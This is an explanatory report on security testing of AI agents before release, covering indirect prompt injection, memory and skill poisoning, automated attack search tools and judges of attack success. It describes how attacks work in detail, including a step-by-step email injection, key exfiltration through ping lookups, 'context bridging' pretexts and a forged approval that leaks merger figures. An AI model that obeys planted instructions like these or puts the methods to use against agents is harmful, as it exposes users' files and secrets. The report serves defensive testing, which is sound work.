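# Validating AI agents before release: what security testing can and cannot establish

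## What does it mean to validate an agent before release?

An AI agent is a language model together with the tools, memory, permissions and surrounding software through which it acts. A chatbot returns text, but an agent can also send an email, run a program or change a database, and it chooses each step based on the result of the last one. Validating an agent means running it under attack before release to see whether someone can make it break its security requirements. This can be done by the developer, who builds the agent, or by the deployer, who uses it in an organisation with its own data and permissions. Either may also hire outside testers.

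The example throughout is a hypothetical AI office assistant that reads an employee's incoming email and can send email and share files from the company's drive. Its main security requirement is that no company file or private message reaches an outsider unless the employee has asked for that.

### The parts of an agent

Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026), a policy post by the company that makes the Claude models, divides an agent into four parts. The model does the reasoning. The harness is the instructions and guardrails the model works under; the office assistant's harness might require it to ask before sharing a file outside the company. Tools are the services the model can call, such as a mail program. The environment is where the agent runs, including the files, websites and systems it can reach. Other bodies divide agents differently. NIST's *Request for Information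 Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), from the US standards institute, describes an agent as at least one generative model plus "scaffolding" software that gives the model its tools. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which six national cyber security agencies wrote together, lists memory and outside data sources as separate parts.

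A weakness in any part of an agent can expose what the other parts protect. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers in industry and at three American universities, describes a case in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The software around the model required human approval for many commands that could send data to unknown places, but it allowed `ping`, which checks whether another computer is reachable, to run without approval. `ping` first looks up the other computer's name on the network. Instructions hidden in a code file could therefore get the agent to read secret keys and send them to the attacker's server as part of the name it looked up. A tester who looked only at how the model answers hostile prompts could easily have missed this, because the flaw was in a list of approved commands.

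The same model can also be much easier to attack in one setting than in another. WorkOS's *AI agent governance* (2026), a software vendor's article, reports figures that Anthropic published for Claude Opus 4.6. In a constrained coding environment, an attacker who adapted to the model's responses had no success in 200 attempts, even with safeguards off. Where the model operated a graphical interface with broader reach, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and attackers succeeded within 200 attempts 78.6% of the time. The two settings presumably differ in more than their tools, so the gap does not measure the effect of any one part. Still, it shows that calling a model secure means little without specifying the setting. A test result applies to the configuration tested: the exact model version, prompts, tools, permissions, memory and defences.

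### How indirect prompt injection works

The attack that dominates agent testing is indirect prompt injection, in which someone places instructions in data the agent will read. US government testers call it agent hijacking. Against the office assistant it could go like this:

1. The attacker sends the employee an email. Most of it looks like a supplier's query, but one paragraph states that, for compliance reasons, the latest contract must go to a certain address before anyone summarises the message.
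2. The employee asks the assistant to summarise the morning's mail.
3. The harness fetches the messages and joins them to the developer's instructions and the employee's request. The model receives all of it as one sequence of tokens, the word fragments that language models process.
4. The model predicts what should come next. If the planted paragraph sways that prediction, the output is a request to call the mail tool with the contract attached.
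5. The harness carries out the request with the employee's permissions, and the contract leaves the company.

The attacker never logged in to anything. The email could influence the agent because step 3 combined trusted and untrusted text into one input. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) at NIST, traces the attack to this lack of separation and treats it as a new form of an old computer security problem.

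Programmers have largely solved SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types a database command into a web form and the database runs it. Parameterised queries prevent this by sending the command and the user's text separately, so the database never treats the text as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that no equivalent exists inside a language model, which only predicts the next token and has no separate channel for data. Developers can mark untrusted passages or train the model to prioritise its own instructions over any in those passages. Both methods make a successful attack less likely without enforcing a boundary between instructions and data.

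Training does help. *VeriGrey* (Zhang, Kang and colleagues, 2026), a paper on automated agent testing, reports that Google's coding agent Gemini CLI flagged a crude injection as suspicious and ignored it. The paper's tool then looks for injections that succeed anyway, for instance by making the attacker's task look like a necessary step in the user's task. So a tester who tries only crude attacks on a current agent will probably see refusals and learn little about how the agent handles better attacks.

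### Other kinds of weakness

Indirect prompt injection is one vulnerability class, a known kind of weakness that can occur many times in one agent. In direct prompt injection, the attacker types the instructions to the agent, so no planted document is needed. The Australian Signals Directorate's guidance gives the example of an insider who asks a software-update agent to install a patch and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it to, even though the insider has no right to delete them.

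Memory lets an attack outlast the conversation in which it began. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* analyses a flaw in ChatGPT's macOS app that let an attacker use text in an untrusted document or website to add instructions to the app's stored "memories". From then on, the app sent the user's conversations to the attacker's server by loading an invisible image whose web address contained the user's words.

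Attackers can also reach an agent through third-party tools and skills (downloadable packages that extend what an agent can do). Zhang and colleagues describe a user who connects a coding agent to an outside security scanner without knowing that an attacker runs it. The scanner returns sensible warnings until the user trusts it. It then replaces a scan result with an instruction to read a secret file and send off the contents.

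Excessive permissions increase the damage an attacker can do, even though they don't let the attacker in. The Australian Signals Directorate gives the example of an email assistant that can write to any inbox when it needs only one. David C's rule is to assume that a successful injection is worth as much to an attacker as direct access to the agent's tools.

Agents are also software and have ordinary software bugs. *AGENTLENS* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) audited five popular open-source coding agents and triggered 44 vulnerabilities, including code injection and path traversal, which gives access to files outside the permitted folder. Twelve of the reported issues now have numbers in CVE, the public register of known software flaws.

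The usual catalogue of such classes is the *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, which OWASP, a non-profit software security project, compiled with more than 100 experts and practitioners (OWASP, 2025). Its entries are goal hijack (which includes hidden prompts), tool misuse, identity and privilege abuse, supply chain vulnerabilities, unexpected code execution, memory and context poisoning, insecure communication between agents, cascading failures, exploitation of people's trust in agents, and rogue agents (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025). Some entries overlap; for example, an email that plants a false memory belongs under at least two. Testers can use the catalogue as a checklist to notice classes they have forgotten, but a completed checklist doesn't show how hard they tried to find vulnerabilities in each class.

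### Vulnerability, exploit, proof, certificate

Within a class, testers distinguish vulnerabilities from exploits. A vulnerability is a specific weakness in a particular configuration. For example, one version of the office assistant sends out files when a message imitates a compliance notice. An exploit is a working attack that uses the vulnerability, in this case a specific email imitating such a notice. A developer who blocks that email may leave the vulnerability in place, and even repairing it may not fix the other vulnerabilities in its class.

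Suspicious code may not be a vulnerability, because an attacker may have no way to reach it or a guardrail may stop the attack partway. Lv and colleagues' tool identified an average of 14 possible attack routes per agent, and 8.8 of them produced a real security violation when the tool ran the agent. The other 37% looked plausible but produced no violation, which is a practical reason to attack a running agent as well as read its code.

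Validation in this sense is not verification. Verification is a proof that a system meets a written specification, for every input the specification covers. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra (1970), in *Notes on Structured Programming*, gives a miniature example, a proof that a two-line program finds the first value in a sequence that satisfies a given condition, whatever the sequence and the condition, provided such a value exists. Engineers can hope to prove something similar about the office assistant's file-sharing tool, say that it never accepts an outside address without a recorded approval. Nobody has a specification of "does what the employee meant" on which a proof could start. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* treats the translation of such wishes into enforceable rules as an open research problem. (Software engineers often use "validation" more broadly, for checking that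 a product meets its users' needs. Zhang and colleagues use it in the security sense.)

Certification is a formal statement by a named body that a defined version of an agent met defined requirements. The requirements may call for tests, proofs, paperwork or all of these. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), a European standard, sets such requirements, and a companion document covers how to assess conformance with them. Assurance is a broader term for all the evidence and argument that give someone grounds to trust the agent, including test results, the agent's design and monitoring after release.

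### Before and after the test

A validation campaign begins with a threat model, which states who the attacker is, what they control, what they know, how often they can try and what they want. For the office assistant, the attacker might be an outsider who can send the employee unlimited emails, knows the product but cannot see its prompts or memory, and wants company files. An attacker with a stolen employee password requires a different test.

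The testers then attack the agent in a sandbox, an isolated copy where a successful attack harms nobody. They use handwritten attacks, automated search or both. A person, a fixed rule, a program or another model judges whether each attack succeeded. When one does, the developer fixes the weakness and the testers retry the attack and variants of it, because a filter that catches one wording may miss another.

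Somebody then has to decide whether and how to release the agent. Besides releasing or delaying it, the developer can remove a tool or require approval for certain actions, and the deployer can begin with a few users and narrow permissions. The Australian Signals Directorate advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. David C adds that if a system cannot tolerate the remaining risk of injection, a language model may be the wrong technology for it. Validation continues after release through monitoring. An attacker will probably need several tries to get an injection right, so a run of failed tool calls can be an early warning.

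Developers and deployers can test different things. The developer has the source code, the prompts and the guardrails, and can repeat an attack thousands of times on a standard configuration. Lv and colleagues assume this kind of access for their auditor, typically a maintainer or in-house security engineer. But the developer of the office assistant does not know which folders a customer will open to it, which other tools the customer will connect, or which strangers can write to the mailbox. Only the deployer can test those. The deployer also controls some of the strongest protections. The *FMF Issue Brief on Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), published by the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, assigns sandboxing, minimal access rights and monitoring to deployers. But the deployer usually cannot see inside the model or consult the developer's test records.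 In January 2026 NIST was still asking the industry what documentation developers should pass down to deployers.

### Dijkstra's remark

Dijkstra wrote that testing can serve "to show the presence of bugs, but never to show their absence". His example was a circuit that multiplied two 27-bit numbers. There are 2^54 such pairs, and at some tens of microseconds each, trying them all would take more than 10,000 years. Any feasible test therefore covers a negligible share of the pairs and may miss whole groups of critical cases. Dijkstra concluded that confidence has to come from the mechanism's structure, because sampling its behaviour from outside can't provide it. But *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out that when the possible inputs are few enough to try them all, testing can prove that no bug exists.

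Testing establishes much less about an agent than about the multiplier. A sound multiplier gives the same answer to the same pair every time, so one correct result is enough to validate that pair. An agent may ignore a malicious email in one run and act on it in the next, because models choose their words partly at random and because the surrounding context changes. One refusal therefore doesn't show that the agent will refuse the same email again. CAISI tested a 2024 model on five hijacking tasks, and the average attack success rate rose from 57% with one attempt to 80% with 25.

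The inputs are also open-ended language. Dijkstra's 2^54 pairs are a huge but finite set, with a regular structure that an engineer can reason about, whereas no one can list the emails that might reach the office assistant. David C notes that there are infinite ways to rephrase an attack, and refusing one phrasing doesn't guarantee that the agent will refuse a paraphrase.

A failure rate that is negligible in ordinary use can be a serious weakness under attack, because the attacker chooses the inputs. If a multiplier fails on one pair of numbers in a trillion, its users will almost certainly never encounter that pair, but an attacker can search for it and then send it to every customer. When CAISI's testers wrote new attacks for the specific model they were testing, those attacks succeeded several times as often as the best standard ones.

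Suppose the office assistant's developer tests it before release. The testers write 24 attack templates, each a fixed pattern for a malicious email, such as a fake compliance notice or a forged reply from a colleague. They run each template in 25 trials, for a total of 600. A trial is one independent run, so each starts with a fresh mailbox and an empty memory. The judge is a program that checks the outgoing mail and the file-sharing log for a marked document. It finds the document in none of the 600 trials. This is a clean result, meaning that no attack in the campaign succeeded. Statistical analysis is needed to determine how high the true success rate could still be. The testers fixed all 24 templates in advance and did not revise them in response to the assistant's replies. They also tested the standard configuration, before any deployer had connected a real mailbox.

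## How does a validation campaign search for weaknesses?

The testers who ran 600 trials against the office assistant used the simplest method, which is to write a list of attacks and replay it. With other methods, testers use the results of earlier runs, or knowledge of how the agent works, to choose what to try next. These methods differ mainly in how much the tester can see.

| Method | What the tester sees | How the tester picks the next attack |
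|---|---|---|
| Replay | Whether each attack succeeded | Takes it from a list fixed in advance |
| Black-box search | Also the agent's responses | Rewrites attacks that failed |
| Grey-box search | Also a log of the agent's internal behaviour | Rewrites attacks that caused new behaviour |
| White-box audit | Also the code, prompts, permissions and guardrails | Traces routes from untrusted input to harmful operations |

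Researchers use the labels "black-box" and "white-box" loosely. Some tools called black-box also read the agent's tool calls. In machine learning, "white-box" often means access to the model's weights, the numbers set during training, but here it means access to the software around the model.

### Replaying known attacks

Much of the research on these methods uses the same test bed, *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which simulates four workplaces: an office with email, a calendar and a cloud drive; a Slack messaging space; a travel agency; and an online bank. The agent gets tools that read and change the data in each. The test bed has 97 user tasks, such as counting a day's appointments, and 27 injection tasks, which are the attacker's goals, such as forwarding a security code that arrived by email. The attack text goes wherever an outsider could plausibly write, such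 as the body of an email or a web page. Pairing every user task with every injection task in the same workplace gives 629 test cases.

Each attack task comes with a short program that inspects the workplace after the run to check, for instance, whether the email went out. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model as the judge because an injection good enough to fool the agent might fool the judge too. A second set of checks records whether the agent finished the user's task, which exposes defences that stop attacks by making the agent useless.

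AgentDojo includes a fixed attack template, which presents the attacker's goal as an important message that the agent must deal with first. In 2024, a version that named neither the user nor the model succeeded in 45.8% of cases against GPT-4o. Addressing the user by the wrong name cut that to 23.2%, so small changes in wording can greatly affect an attack's success rate.

The template works less well against newer models. When *AutoPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) replayed it against two of them, it succeeded in 10.4% of cases on Qwen3.6-35B and 4.1% on Claude Haiku 5.5. Part of the drop may come from the test bed, which now has 949 cases. The office workplace, which is the hardest to attack, has grown from 38% of the cases to 59%. But these rates understate how vulnerable the newer agents are. A program that rewrote the attacks in response to failures succeeded in more than 70% of AgentDojo's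 cases. Replay takes little effort and is repeatable, so it is good for checking that an old flaw hasn't come back, but it is a poor way to look for new ones.

### Black-box search

A black-box tester sends an attack, observes what the agent does and rewrites the attack if it fails. Software can do all of this. Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026), in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, adapted a method called TAP (Tree of Attacks with Pruning), in which one language model writes attacks and another scores them. The search starts with three attacks and branches into three variants of each. The scoring model rates every variant from 1 to 10 on how willing the agent seemed to comply. At most eight variants advance to the next round, and the search runs for at most five rounds. An attack scores higher if the agent agrees to the request but gets the tool call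 wrong than if the agent ignores the request, so the search can build on attacks that partly work.

The scoring model's predictions were often wrong. Only 52.3% of the attacks it predicted would work against Qwen3-4B, a small open model, did work. These errors wasted effort but didn't corrupt the results, because AgentDojo's own checks determined which attacks had succeeded.

TAP achieved the attacker's goal on Qwen3-4B about 45% of the time. A method that used the model's weights to choose the attack's tokens did so 24% of the time, and in a side experiment it did no better than choosing the tokens at random. More information about the target therefore helps only if it guides the search toward attacks that work.

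The model that writes the attacks matters at least as much. Hofer and colleagues searched for attack wordings that would work across many tasks. The success rate on Qwen3-4B was 10.7% when GPT-5-mini wrote the attacks and 45.2% when GPT-5 did, with the same search settings. Attack-writing models can also refuse to help. In an early version, 37% of the attacks left at the end of failed searches were empty, and some contained a warning to the target that the text was malicious. Better instructions cut the empty ones to 2%. A tester who doesn't read the attacks could easily mistake such failures for evidence that the agent is secure.

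Some black-box tools learn before the campaign begins. *Agent Against Agent* (2026) describes one, PIMiner, that accumulates knowledge from earlier attacks to give each new search a better starting point. The paper presents this as an alternative that needs less computing than training an attacker by reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-Red, an attacker trained that way, needed about as much computing as fine-tuning a frontier model.

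### Grey-box search: how VeriGrey works

Grey-box search comes from fuzzing, a way of testing ordinary software by feeding it huge numbers of altered inputs. A grey-box fuzzer adds a little code to the program to record which branches each input reaches. A branch is one of the paths the program can take at a decision point. *NeuronFuzz* (2026) explains in its background section that inputs that reach a new branch get more "energy", meaning the fuzzer is more likely to pick them for further alteration. Over time, the fuzzer reaches parts of the program that random inputs rarely would. OSS-Fuzz, a public fuzzing service, has found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities this way across 1,000 open-source projects.

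VeriGrey, Zhang and colleagues' tool, applies this to agents by logging the sequence of tool calls instead of counting branches, and it treats a sequence that hasn't occurred before as new behaviour. Branch counts might not distinguish a coding agent reading a file from one overwriting it, because the software around the model may run much the same code both times: it takes the model's output, finds the tool named there and calls it. The log of tool calls records which tool the model chose.

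A campaign goes like this:

1. The tester wraps each tool in a logging layer that notes the tool's name and arguments before running it as usual.
2. VeriGrey puts each of the attacker's goals into AgentDojo's fixed template. These attacks are the seeds.
3. It runs the agent on the user's task once with each seed and stores the tool sequences.
4. It picks a seed and decides how many variants to make. The seed earns one variant for triggering a new tool, one for a new step from one tool to another, and one for a new sequence.
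5. A language model writes the variants, and VeriGrey runs the agent on each.
6. A variant that achieves the goal goes on the list of vulnerabilities. A variant that fails but produces a new tool sequence becomes a seed.
7. Steps 4 to 6 repeat until the attacker has achieved every goal or the budget runs out.

Suppose the attacker wants to get a contract from the office assistant while it summarises the morning's mail. The first seed fails, and the log shows that the assistant read the inbox and wrote its summary. A variant also fails, but this time the assistant searched the company drive as well. Because this added a new tool, a new step and a new sequence, the campaign derives three more variants from that attack. A tester who recorded only success or failure would have seen two identical failures and might have discarded the better attack.

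VeriGrey can detect when a run produces a new tool sequence, but it gives no estimate of how much remains unexplored. A fuzzer that measures branch coverage can report that it reached, say, 80% of a program's branches, because the number of branches is fixed. Nobody can list all the tool sequences an agent might produce, particularly when the log includes arguments.

Random changes to an English sentence mostly produce nonsense, so VeriGrey has a language model rewrite failed attacks. The model receives the attacker's goal, the failed attack, the tool calls that followed and a guess at what the user asked for. It must then invent a reason why the user's task can't be finished without the attacker's step, a strategy that Zhang and colleagues call context bridging. The tool calls help the model work out why the attack failed. If the agent never departed from the user's task, the pretext needs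 improving. If the agent tried to comply but got stuck, the attack needs more detailed directions.

### What VeriGrey found

Zhang and colleagues ran 582 campaigns, one for each combination of AgentDojo's 97 user tasks, two search methods and three models. Each campaign was limited to 100 runs of the agent and had an average of 8.7 goals, which allowed about a dozen runs per goal. The score is the share of a campaign's goals that the search achieved at least once, averaged over the campaigns.

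| Model behind the agent | Black-box baseline | VeriGrey |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 37.7% | 70.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 36.8% | 47.4% |
| Qwen-3 235B | 67.6% | 81.7% |

The 70.7% is the share of goals achieved, not the share of attacks that worked. A goal counts in full even if a dozen attacks failed before one succeeded. Readers also can't tell from the rows which model is safest, because in every campaign the model behind the agent also wrote the attacks. Replacing GPT-4.1 with Gemini 2.5 Flash changed both the target and the attacker, so the difference in results may be due to an agent that was harder to fool or an attacker that was worse at fooling it.

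The baseline also calls for caution because Zhang and colleagues wrote it themselves, inspired by AgentVigil, a black-box tool whose code was not public. The baseline lacks both tool-sequence feedback and context bridging, so the 33-point gap on GPT-4.1 combines the effects of both. To separate them, the researchers switched off one feature at a time. VeriGrey achieved 59.6% of goals without the feedback and 44.0% without context bridging.

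Without feedback, VeriGrey is close to a black-box tester that writes better attacks, and this version beat the baseline by 22 points. Most of VeriGrey's advantage seems to come from these better-written attacks, which require only a guess at the user's task and no access to the agent's internals. Feedback added 11 points overall, but on the goals that AgentDojo classes as hard, removing it halved the score from 43.3% to 21.6%. These goals usually need longer chains of tool calls, and a search that rewards new chains is more likely to complete one. Such chains are common outside AgentDojo. *ChainFuzzer* (2026), which describes another grey-box tool, reports 365 flaws in 19 of 20 popular agent applications, and 83% of them required more than one tool.

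The researchers then added four defences, one at a time, and repeated the comparison on GPT-4.1 with 31 of the user tasks. Prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after every tool result. Data delimiters are marks around tool results, used with an instruction to the model to ignore any commands inside them. A detector is a small classifier that stops the agent when a tool result looks like an injection. A tool filter has the model choose the tools it needs before it reads anything untrusted, and blocks the rest.

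| Defence | User tasks completed without attack | Goals achieved, baseline | Goals achieved, VeriGrey |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.0% | 41.2% | 69.7% |
| Prompt sandwiching | 86.5% | 17.4% | 65.2% |
| Data delimiters | 81.0% | 36.4% | 67.6% |
| Detector | 50.4% | 5.2% | 21.6% |
| Tool filter | 81.7% | 12.8% | 17.4% |

Prompt sandwiching removes almost none of the risk against VeriGrey, though a developer who had only the baseline would conclude that it removes more than half with no drawback. Debenedetti and colleagues predicted in 2024 that the defence was unlikely to withstand attackers who adapt to it. The detector works against both searches, but it also blocks so much legitimate work that the agent completes only half of its tasks. The tool filter performs best. It would suit the office assistant when the employee wants a summary, since reading mail doesn't require sending any. It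 can't help when the user's task needs the same tools as the attack, which Debenedetti and colleagues found in 17% of their cases.

#### Two real agents

AgentDojo's agents exist for testing, so Zhang and colleagues also attacked two that people use. The first was the coding agent Gemini CLI. They wrote ten attacker goals, five easy and five hard, and allowed 50 runs for each group of five. VeriGrey and the baseline both achieved all five easy goals, but VeriGrey achieved four of the hard goals and the baseline one. The hard goals involved files outside the folder where the agent was supposed to work. Gemini CLI's file tools stay inside that folder, but its command-line tool doesn't.

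The feedback helped with one of the hard goals, stealing login keys from the user's home folder. The agent twice accepted the pretext and tried to comply, but failed. Each attempt used a new shell command, and a later one succeeded. Both methods failed at one goal, making the machine download and run a program at regular intervals, because none of the attacks got the agent to install the scheduling program this required.

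With the tool filter on, VeriGrey achieved five goals and the baseline achieved three. One of the baseline's three was a goal that VeriGrey missed with the filter on and that the baseline had missed with it off. The filter is unlikely to have made the agent easier to attack for that goal. Luck is the more plausible explanation, since with about ten runs per goal it can easily change a score by one or two.

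The second agent was OpenClaw, a personal assistant that users extend with skills from a public registry called ClawHub. Security scanners had flagged 74 of these skills as malicious or suspicious, and the researchers chose ten whose harm would be visible in the agent's log. With each of the three models tested, one of the ten original skills made the agent misbehave. VeriGrey then rewrote the skills, using up to 20 runs for each. After the rewrites, all ten made the agent misbehave on Kimi-K2.5, nine on Claude Opus 4.6 and eight on GPT-5.2.

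The rewritten skills mostly made the harmful action look routine, for example by presenting it as an ordinary setup step or inventing an example of its use. In one case the agent recognised the skill's description as a likely attack but kept running commands until it had run the attacker's. Some of the increase in successful attacks may come from repeated tries. Even so, a tester who replayed only the ten original skills would have reported that OpenClaw resists 90% of them.

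All of these campaigns took place within single sessions, so they couldn't find an attack that plants something in the agent's memory to take effect in a later session. Other fuzzers do test memory, including one described in *When Correct Memory Goes Wrong* (2026) that varies either the stored memory or the user's question while keeping the other fixed. The researchers also chose the goals, so VeriGrey would not have registered a weakness that served a different one. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 are old models by late 2026, so the percentages are weak evidence about current agents, but in the AutoPI results adaptive search still outperformed replay on newer agents.

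### White-box auditing

VeriGrey provokes an agent to find out what it does, whereas AgentLens, the auditing tool of Lv and colleagues, starts by reading the agent's code and configuration. It lists components such as tools, memory and the model interface, and draws a graph showing which components call or pass data to others. It then marks possible weaknesses on the graph, some taken from public vulnerability databases and others from a scan by Claude Code using ten sets of instructions derived from the OWASP catalogue. It also marks guardrails, because an attack will have to get past them.

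Next, AgentLens traces every route from a place where an outsider's text can enter to an operation that could do harm, such as running a command or writing a file. It discards near-duplicates, and a language model writes an attack for each remaining route and works it into a realistic conversation of up to five turns. Finally, AgentLens runs the agent to see whether the harm occurs, and security experts review the findings.

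A flaw in the coding agent Aider shows what the graph is for. One function in Aider finds web addresses in the user's instructions and asks whether to fetch them. Another fetches the pages. Neither checks where the addresses lead. Cloud servers commonly have an internal address that gives out information about the machine and that outsiders should never be able to reach. AgentLens joined the two functions into one route and tested it with a project file that presented the internal address as the location of documentation. Aider asked for confirmation, received it and sent the request. The confirmation step was a guardrail, but it relied on the user to notice that the address was internal.

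Lv and colleagues compared AgentLens with two other tools on Aider and on Langflow, an application for building agents. AgentLens found 11 confirmed flaws in Langflow and 8 in Aider. AgentFuzz, a grey-box fuzzer, found 3 in Langflow and none in Aider. In Aider, it identified 171 chains of function calls that might lead to a dangerous operation, but none of the 30 test messages it generated reached one. Agent Audit, which analyzes code without running it, found none in Langflow and 3 in Aider. Its false alarms in Langflow included dummy passwords in test files.

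It is harder to tell how many flaws AgentLens misses. In a test on 20 publicly known flaws in one version of OpenClaw, it found 15 and missed five. Claude Opus 4.6, the model that AgentLens runs on, found at most two alone, so the method clearly helps. No such list exists for the coding agents, and Lv and colleagues acknowledge that they can't establish how many flaws remain. When they repeated the attack-writing stage on Aider five times, the count varied between 7 and 8.

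Grey-box search and white-box auditing find different flaws. AgentLens found, among other flaws, that the coding agent Roo-Code received a login code over an unencrypted connection. An eavesdropper could exploit this without planting any text, so VeriGrey would never find it by rewriting injections. But reading the code cannot establish whether a model will act on a particular email. AgentLens has to run the agent to find that out, and it tries far fewer wordings than a fuzzer would.

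The tester's access often determines the choice of search method. The office assistant's developer can use every method. A deployer without the source code may still be able to log tool calls, which is enough for a grey-box search. An outside tester with an ordinary customer account has to use a black-box search.

### The search affects the count

Four versions of the search attacked the same GPT-4.1 agents on AgentDojo, each with a budget of 100 runs. They achieved 37.7%, 44.0%, 59.6% and 70.7% of the attacker's goals. The number of flaws a campaign finds therefore depends on the search as well as the agent, and a low number can mean either a strong agent or a weak search. Two agents' scores are comparable only if the same search produced both, and even then a search that suits one agent better will distort the comparison.

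A high success rate can also mislead if it comes from one trick that worked many times. Damianakis and Psounis therefore report technique coverage alongside the success rate. They start from a taxonomy of 34 techniques for constructing an injection, such as faking the source of the text or applying social pressure, and count how many produced at least one success. Their tool tries every technique in turn, and more than 90% of them worked against Qwen3.6-35B. No rival tool got above 65%. This measure favours a tool built on the same taxonomy, so they also compared the attacks using measures that don't depend on it.

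A search with a higher success rate can find far fewer distinct vulnerabilities. *ASPIRE* (2026) treats red-teaming as open-ended discovery of an agent's vulnerabilities. In one of its experiments, cited by Damianakis and Psounis, a search that kept refining whatever had worked succeeded 45.5% of the time and found 24 distinct vulnerabilities, while one that kept trying new things succeeded 40.0% of the time and found 81. A developer who wants to repair the agent would learn far more from the second search.

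Where the tester places the attack also limits the search. AgentDojo places its attacks in the data that tools return. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) criticises AgentDojo as static and introduces a larger test bed with more than 50 simulated services, including copies of Gmail and PayPal. Its attacking agent chooses the attack's location as well as its wording. Text hidden in skills and tools succeeded consistently more often than text in the environment, such as an email. A campaign that attacked the office assistant only through malicious emails would miss weaknesses to attacks through skills and tools.

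*GreyZone* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) provides a way to test the security testing tools themselves. It includes ten open-source agent applications and 46 attack scenarios, each with a judge that checks what happened instead of relying on the tool's own report of success. So far, the researchers have tested one tool, an automated red-teaming service called Promptfoo, on two of the applications.

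In the first case, Promptfoo posed as a colleague and sent a coding agent ten messages to try to get it to reveal a secret key, but the agent never did. Zhou and colleagues point out that such a result shows only that the tool failed to demonstrate the attack under those conditions, because the agent may have resisted well or the tool may have attacked badly.

The second case involved a company assistant that could contact a private agent holding a confidential memo about a merger. Promptfoo posed as an ordinary employee with no right to see the memo and had five messages to get its contents. The assistant refused the first request and kept asking for proof of clearance. In the fourth message, Promptfoo invented a manager's approval. The assistant accepted this without checking but couldn't find the private agent. The fifth message explained how to contact it, and the assistant fetched the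 memo's figures and posted them in the group chat. A campaign limited to four messages would have missed this leak.

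## What does a reported weakness prove?

In the company assistant case, four messages failed and the fifth got the merger figures posted in the group chat. An ordinary employee was never supposed to see those figures, so this one leak proves that the configuration can break its security requirement. Even a thousand further refusals would only lower the estimate of how often the attack works.

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes attack testing that provides an "existence proof" from testing that measures a rate. An existence proof needs only one genuine success, whereas a rate is meaningful only for a defined set of attacks and number of attempts. Even a rare success matters, because attackers can try again. An attack that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance (1 − 0.99^392) of working at least once in 392 independent attempts.

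All of this assumes that the reported success really happened.

### Proposed, permitted and completed actions

An attack that works through a tool has three steps, and it can fail at any of them. The model proposes an action, such as emailing a contract to a stranger. The software around the model permits the action. Then the tool runs, and the stranger receives the contract.

In *LivePI*, Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban (2026) tested OpenClaw on a real virtual machine with test accounts for email, chat and a cryptocurrency wallet. With GPT-5.3-Codex as the model, 27.2% of 169 attacks succeeded. They then added an input filter and a gate that allows each proposed tool call, blocks it or holds it for human approval, and no attack succeeded. But the gate acts only after the model has chosen an action, so the result doesn't show that the model became harder to fool. The researchers also counted a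 call held for approval as stopped, which is correct only if the human rejects it.

In the Gemini CLI experiment, Zhang and colleagues gave the agent permission for every action in advance. Their successful attacks prove that the model would propose the harmful actions and that the machine would carry them out, but not that the attacks would get past a user who has to approve each command.

Some researchers report partial successes separately from completed attacks. *WebTrap* (2026), which attacks browser agents, reports how often agents begin to pursue the attacker's goal and how often they complete it. The first rate is a useful warning, since a better attack might get those agents to complete the goal, but only the second shows completed harm. *Chaining Skills to Hijack LLM Agents* (2026) also separates preparing a harmful action from performing it. Its file-deletion check specifies the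 target file before the run, so deleting an unrelated temporary file doesn't count.

An action can also pass every technical control and still be a violation. *Trusted Credentials, Untrusted Behavior* (2026) gives the example of an agent that is debugging a failed job in one project when a poisoned log leads it to read another project's files. The user has access to both projects, so the operating system records nothing unusual. A judge can recognise the violation only if it has the user's request.

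### How judges go wrong

| Judge | Evidence | Typical false alarm | Typical miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| State check | Mail logs, files, account records | A change the user authorised | Harm outside the check's definition |
| Keyword rule | Words in the reply | A refusal that quotes the attack | Compliance in unexpected words |
| Model judge | A transcript or part of one | A busy run that achieved nothing | Harm that the transcript doesn't show |
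| Human review | Whatever the tester supplies | A partial or ambiguous success | A run that nobody sent for review |

State checks are usually the most reliable, because an agent's statement that it leaked a secret doesn't mean it did. Zhou and colleagues give their judges access to records that the attacker can't reach. In one online shop scenario, the judge looks for payments newly marked as refunded during a task that didn't authorise refunds. But a state check detects only the outcomes its designer defined. In one Gemini CLI run, the agent downloaded and ran the attacker's program, but the run counted as a failed attack because the agent didn't also schedule the program to run again, as the goal required. Similarly, the office assistant's judge looks for a marked document in outgoing mail, so it could miss a contract that the assistant summarised in its own words.

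Keyword rules are easy to run but crude. In *Agentic Security*, a review of the tools and failures of AI penetration testing, Noumi, Nowshin and colleagues (2026) report that their own test software once recorded many successful attacks on a model. When they read the responses, they found that most were refusals that repeated the harmful phrase, which was enough to trigger the rule.

Model judges vary widely in accuracy. In *PISmith* (2026), a model judge agreed with human reviewers on 196 of 200 prompt injection cases, and all four errors were false alarms. *ATTCK-R* (2026), which attacks chat models over long conversations, estimates that its judge counts 12% of failed attacks as successes and misses 15% of successful ones. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) had people label thousands of chatbot responses to attacks and found that four published judges did little better than chance. That sample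 included only responses that another automatic judge had already flagged as harmful, which left out the easy refusals, so the four judges would probably do better over a whole campaign. Still, a judge's accuracy on one kind of attack is poor evidence of its accuracy on another.

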